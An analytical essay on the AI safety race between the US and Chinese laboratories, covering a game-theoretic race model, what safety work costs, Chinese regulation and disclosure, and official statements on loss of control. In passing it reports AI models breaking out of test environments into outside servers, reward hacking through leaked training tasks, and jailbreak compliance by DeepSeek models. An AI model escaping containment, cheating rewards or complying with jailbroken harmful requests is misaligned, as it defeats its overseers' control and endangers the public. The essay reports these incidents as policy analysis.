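score = c − s

The AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

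Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, itself included. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The extra risk matters only if the team wins, which happens one time in n. Teams stop cutting when the gain and the loss balance:

s × e / µ = 1 / n, so s = µ / (e × n)

Teams choose total safety when µ/(ne) is at least 1, where n is the number of teams, e is the enmity between them, and µ is how much capability matters relative to safety. With µ = 1, two teams with maximum enmity (n = 2, e = 1) both choose a safety level of s = 0.5, and the winner causes a disaster half the time. With five such teams, the chance of disaster is 80%. If the two rivals were half as hostile, they would take every precaution.

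Merging teams makes this race safer, so a state that pooled its laboratories into one project would reduce the danger, other things being equal. Knowledge about capability makes the race more dangerous. If the two bitter rivals know their own capability, or each other's, the chance of disaster rises from a half to two-thirds.

Total safety lowers a team's score by one point. If the maximum capability, µ, is 1, the most capable team possible with total safety would only tie with the least capable team with none. If µ is 2, two rivals who know neither team's capability choose total safety. Armstrong and colleagues did not estimate µ for AI, so the model shows what follows if safety is a large handicap, but not whether it is.

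### What the work costs

On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimates that safety testing would cost about a thousandth as much as training GPT-6, which had not yet come out. He puts the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that test AI models, at $5 million and $15 million, allows $25 million for a company to do similar work itself, and compares these sums with a training cost of $25–75 billion. People at AI laboratories told him that complexity, staff and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested 1% of training costs in all. He allows another 1% for the next round of regulation. If America could otherwise train a model ten times as large as China's best, this 2% would reduce that to 9.8 times.

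His figure for the training cost looks too high, since OpenAI's commitments for all its compute in 2026 come to about $50 billion. If one run cost $5 billion, the tests would add 0.5% to the cost. This correction hardly affects his argument, because when compute doubles every nine months, a 1% difference equals about four days of growth.

An estimate this low almost removes the incentive to cheat in the race model. Suppose two teams' capabilities range over a factor of ten in compute and total safety costs 1%. On a logarithmic scale, the range is about 230 times the cost, so µ is about 230. Even bitter rivals who knew each other's strength would then run a risk of less than half a percent.

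But Alexander priced the tests in American bills, and a company can run all of them without having a safe AI. Nobody knows what total safety would cost for a system more capable than people, and some items cost more than testing does:

- Pauses. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). In August it had announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Together these cost at most 25 days.
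- Compute for research. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured, over four years, to research on controlling superintelligence. A company that took a fifth of its compute back from such research would have 25% more for everything else, which is worth about three months.
- Staff. Researchers who are good at safety work are usually good at making models more capable too.

If testing takes four days, the first two items add up to just under four months. That is more than half of the six to seven months by which the best downloadable Chinese model trailed on cybersecurity tests in October. But within a year OpenAI disbanded the team that was to use the promised compute, so American companies have probably lost less time than this.

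Chinese laboratories also have little safety work left to cut. CMLKevin and Sun (2026), in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, estimate that the main companies each have only 5 to 10 people working on harm reduction and alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intended). A company can cut that expense only once, and these companies still trail the leaders.

A delay could lose a state far more ground late in a race. If AI did most of the research and the leader's capability doubled every month, a two-month pause would forgo a fourfold gain. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues set the crisis of their scenario at such a point, with the Chinese project two months behind. The 1% estimate for today's testing rules therefore doesn't show how much ground a state would lose by pausing then.

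### Work that a careless project still needs

In the model, safety always lowers a team's score. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, objected that teams have reason to be safe in some respects because an unsafe product may not work.

Reinforcement learning is a good example, because a model that can get the reward by cheating learns to cheat, and its owner gets a worse model. CMLKevin and Sun report that two-thirds of the training tasks Xiaomi released with its MiMo v2.6 model leaked information through the log of earlier code changes, where a model could look up the answer instead of working it out. They say Chinese laboratories put too few people on such faults because managers want senior researchers elsewhere and want to avoid any delay. They hope to audit tasks for the laboratories, which gives them an incentive to find the problem serious, but Xiaomi's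 tasks are public and anyone can check them.

An owner also needs to keep its models inside the machines meant to hold them. In 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a test. Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three in which its Claude models had got into other organisations' systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. A state that planned to give such models to its army would want to find such failures first. The builders of the N1, the Soviet moon rocket, saved money by leaving out a test stand, and they lost all four rockets.

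| Safety work | Whom it mainly protects | What a project gains by dropping it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for help with weapons or hacking | The public | Days or weeks |
| Holding back a finished model | The public | Possibly months of sales and use |
| Research on controlling stronger models | Everyone, including the owner | Up to about three months, if it takes a fifth of compute |
| Repairing training tasks that reward cheating | The owner | Some staff time, and a worse model |
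| Containing models and guarding them from thieves | The owner and outsiders | Some staff time, with a risk of theft or a forced stop |

Some of this work could even lengthen a careful country's lead. Alexander points out that rules for secure data centres keep spies out as well as models in, and that the tracking devices that safety advocates want on chips to monitor treaties would also expose smugglers. He concludes it is too early to say whether safety rules slow America down relative to China. The argument is weakest for the second row of the table, where the owner bears the cost and outsiders get most of the benefit.

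### Censorship and catastrophe in Chinese rules

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and it covers much that American engineers would not call AI safety. According to China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), Chinese ideas of safe AI differ fundamentally from Western ones.

Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to keep its output in line with "core socialist values". If a service could sway public opinion, the company must also carry out a security assessment and register with the regulator. The official standard requires testing the model's output with at least 2,000 questions. A model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. China therefore requires more testing of a chatbot before release than the United States does, and Chinese companies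 cannot skip it. Most of this testing concerns what the public may read, and a model that passed could still help somebody make a weapon. Officials began to build a benchmark for data leaks and hallucinations (a model's confident false statements) in July 2026, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026).

Official planning documents deal more directly with catastrophe. The 2025 national emergency plan puts AI security incidents in the same category as earthquakes and epidemics, according to the post *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*. The post infers that officials think AI could soon kill large numbers of people, but the list is weak evidence for that. The AI Safety Governance Framework, from the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, is more specific. The risks it names include AI helping with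 weapons of mass destruction and AI systems copying themselves without permission. Its third version, of September 2026, includes loss of control, according to the governance specialist Nicolas Miailhe, interviewed in *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* (张, 2026). The framework is guidance, though, so companies can ignore it more easily than they could a law.

China has no national AI law yet, but its planning agency promised on 3 November to speed one up, according to 财新网's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). The agency wants safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, and it wants companies to disclose risks, incidents and weaknesses. It also promised transition periods and "sandboxes", where companies can experiment under looser rules. The Supreme People's Court has filled some of the gap with an opinion on AI liability, according to Yablonskaya's *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor,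 Issue 2 (October 2026)* (2026). Under the opinion, a person harmed by a software system must show that the provider was at fault. Developers owe more care the more autonomous their system is, and a stricter standard applies to robots.

Enforcement may matter more than any of these texts. *Local detours on a narrow path* quotes a study of Chinese AI regulation that found enforcement "selective and uneven" and carried out in campaigns when the Party or the state wanted them. Such a regulator can act very quickly on an order from above but is unlikely to stop a project the leadership wants.

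### What Chinese leaders say about losing control

In July 2026 Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects this and similar statements by ministers and scientists. One of the scientists, Andrew Yao, has warned that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people. He helps lead China's AI safety institute, which opened in 2025 and which Carnegie Endowment (2025) treats as evidence that ideas about AI safety can spread between political systems. MIRI, an American research institute that campaigns against building superintelligence, was looking for hopeful statements, and governments can easily make speeches about safety without acting on them.

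A November 2026 essay is harder to dismiss because it appeared in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, 青原 (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion, or rapid self-improvement, AI might develop unexpected goals and threaten human survival. 青原 also wanted regulators to leave industry reasonable room to experiment, attacked unnamed countries for their export controls, and argued that cooperation should start with less sensitive matters, such as climate warnings and disaster relief.

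*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at Carnegie, calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Others may read the essay as the journal's own opinion. The essay did not propose slowing down, and neither has the government. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for pacing frontier development worldwide, the foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering". Lian Jye Su, an analyst quoted in The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026), said China would not accept a pause designed by American companies. Beijing released its new risk framework the same month, so it can evidently take a danger seriously and still refuse to slow down.

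### What Chinese laboratories publish

SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026 and found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6%. Only nine had results by the day of release, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have run tests privately. The count also makes them look somewhat worse than they are, because each company averaged about twenty releases a year, and many must have been small variants of one model. Even so, companies that tested their main models and wanted people to know it would have published more than nine results on time.

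Some Chinese organisations have published safety frameworks like those American laboratories use. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI set out "red lines" that no model should cross and "yellow lines" that should trigger closer study. The state laboratory went further than most of the companies whose models people use.

Independent tests of Chinese models are few, and the best known is more than a year old. In September 2025 the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published tests of three DeepSeek models. Under a common jailbreaking technique, the most secure of the three complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. DeepSeek's models also repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives about four times as often as the American models, so DeepSeek had tuned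 its models more thoroughly for politics than against misuse. The center is a US government office with an interest in the result, but the gap in compliance is too large for bias alone to explain.

These results concern misuse by customers and are weak evidence of whether a model would escape its owner's control, since a laboratory could be careless about one risk and careful about the other. Chinese companies do not seem especially worried about either. jacquesthibs thinks these companies believe in human-level AI but not yet in superintelligence, and reports that Zhipu, now Z.ai, wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

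### Would a one-party state be more careful?

One argument for expecting caution is that the Chinese Communist Party fears rival powers inside the country. An AI that pursued its own goals would be such a rival, and so would a company that controlled a powerful AI. The Party has put control ahead of growth before, as in November 2020, when it stopped the share sale of Ant Group, a financial technology company, days before what would have been the largest listing in history. It could also halt a training run without a court case or a vote.

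Chan (2026) argues in *How China became climate-pilled* that Chinese policymakers came to believe in the danger of climate change in the late 2000s and then acted on a very large scale. He thinks they will treat AI safety the same way only if they see it as a domestic priority and not a foreign demand. China was already the world's largest emitter of carbon dioxide by the late 2000s, so the precedent is less comforting for a danger that might arrive quickly.

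The Party may also overestimate its power to control a dangerous AI. Western researchers worry about an AI that nobody can stop, but Beijing might respond to one by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and arresting those responsible, according to The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026). That would work only if officials noticed the trouble in time and the model ran on machines they controlled. Chinese companies have released many of their models for anyone to download. Alibaba's Qwen models have had more than 600 million downloads, and developers have built over 170,000 variants, according to ifeng. A blackout in China would not stop copies running abroad. In July 2026 Reuters reported that regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the best models, a plan that ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* discusses. Such limits would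 make a shutdown easier, whatever their purpose.

Safety also depends on bad news reaching the leadership. The Soviet nuclear industry kept the 1957 explosion at Mayak secret for three decades and failed to pass on warnings that might have prevented Chernobyl. In early January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about a new disease. Three weeks later, the Chinese government sealed off the city. It reacted late, and then with a force that few democracies would have used. Reacting this way is dangerous if an AI does most of its damage in the first weeks.

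AI researchers work under the same constraints. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek engineer, on how society might live with superhuman AI. Liu broke off one line of thought because he worried it would not get past the censors. An engineer who censors his political speculation would presumably be even more careful with evidence that his employer's model had misbehaved. In the race model, secrecy about capabilities makes teams safer because nobody knows how close a rival is, but the model leaves out the warnings that secrecy could hide.

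### American companies under the same pressure

American companies disclose more than Chinese ones. The public knows about the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models because the companies reported them, and a similar incident in China could easily have stayed private. American staff also speak up, and employees at both companies are reportedly worried that unreleased models are becoming too powerful to launch safely (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). California's law SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety policy and bars them from punishing whistleblowers. China has no equivalent protection for an engineer who goes to a newspaper.

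Greater openness has not removed the pressure to race. OpenAI had a safety policy, but its models still broke into Hugging Face, and the company's pauses came after incidents. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has published a statement by senior figures at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that asks the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. None of the three companies offered to slow down alone. President Trump called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy", Lee reports, and said after meeting Xi in September that he still meant to outpace China. The two governments agreed to hold talks and set up a channel for reporting incidents, and in November Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", but neither government promised to slow AI development.

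On this evidence, Chinese companies do less safety work than the leading American ones, but the two governments differ little in their willingness to slow down. People in both countries give similar reasons for continuing. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) reports often hearing Americans argue that they cannot slow down unless China does, and that China won't. Liu wrote that if he slacked off, or even sabotaged his company's training, other companies' models would still advance.
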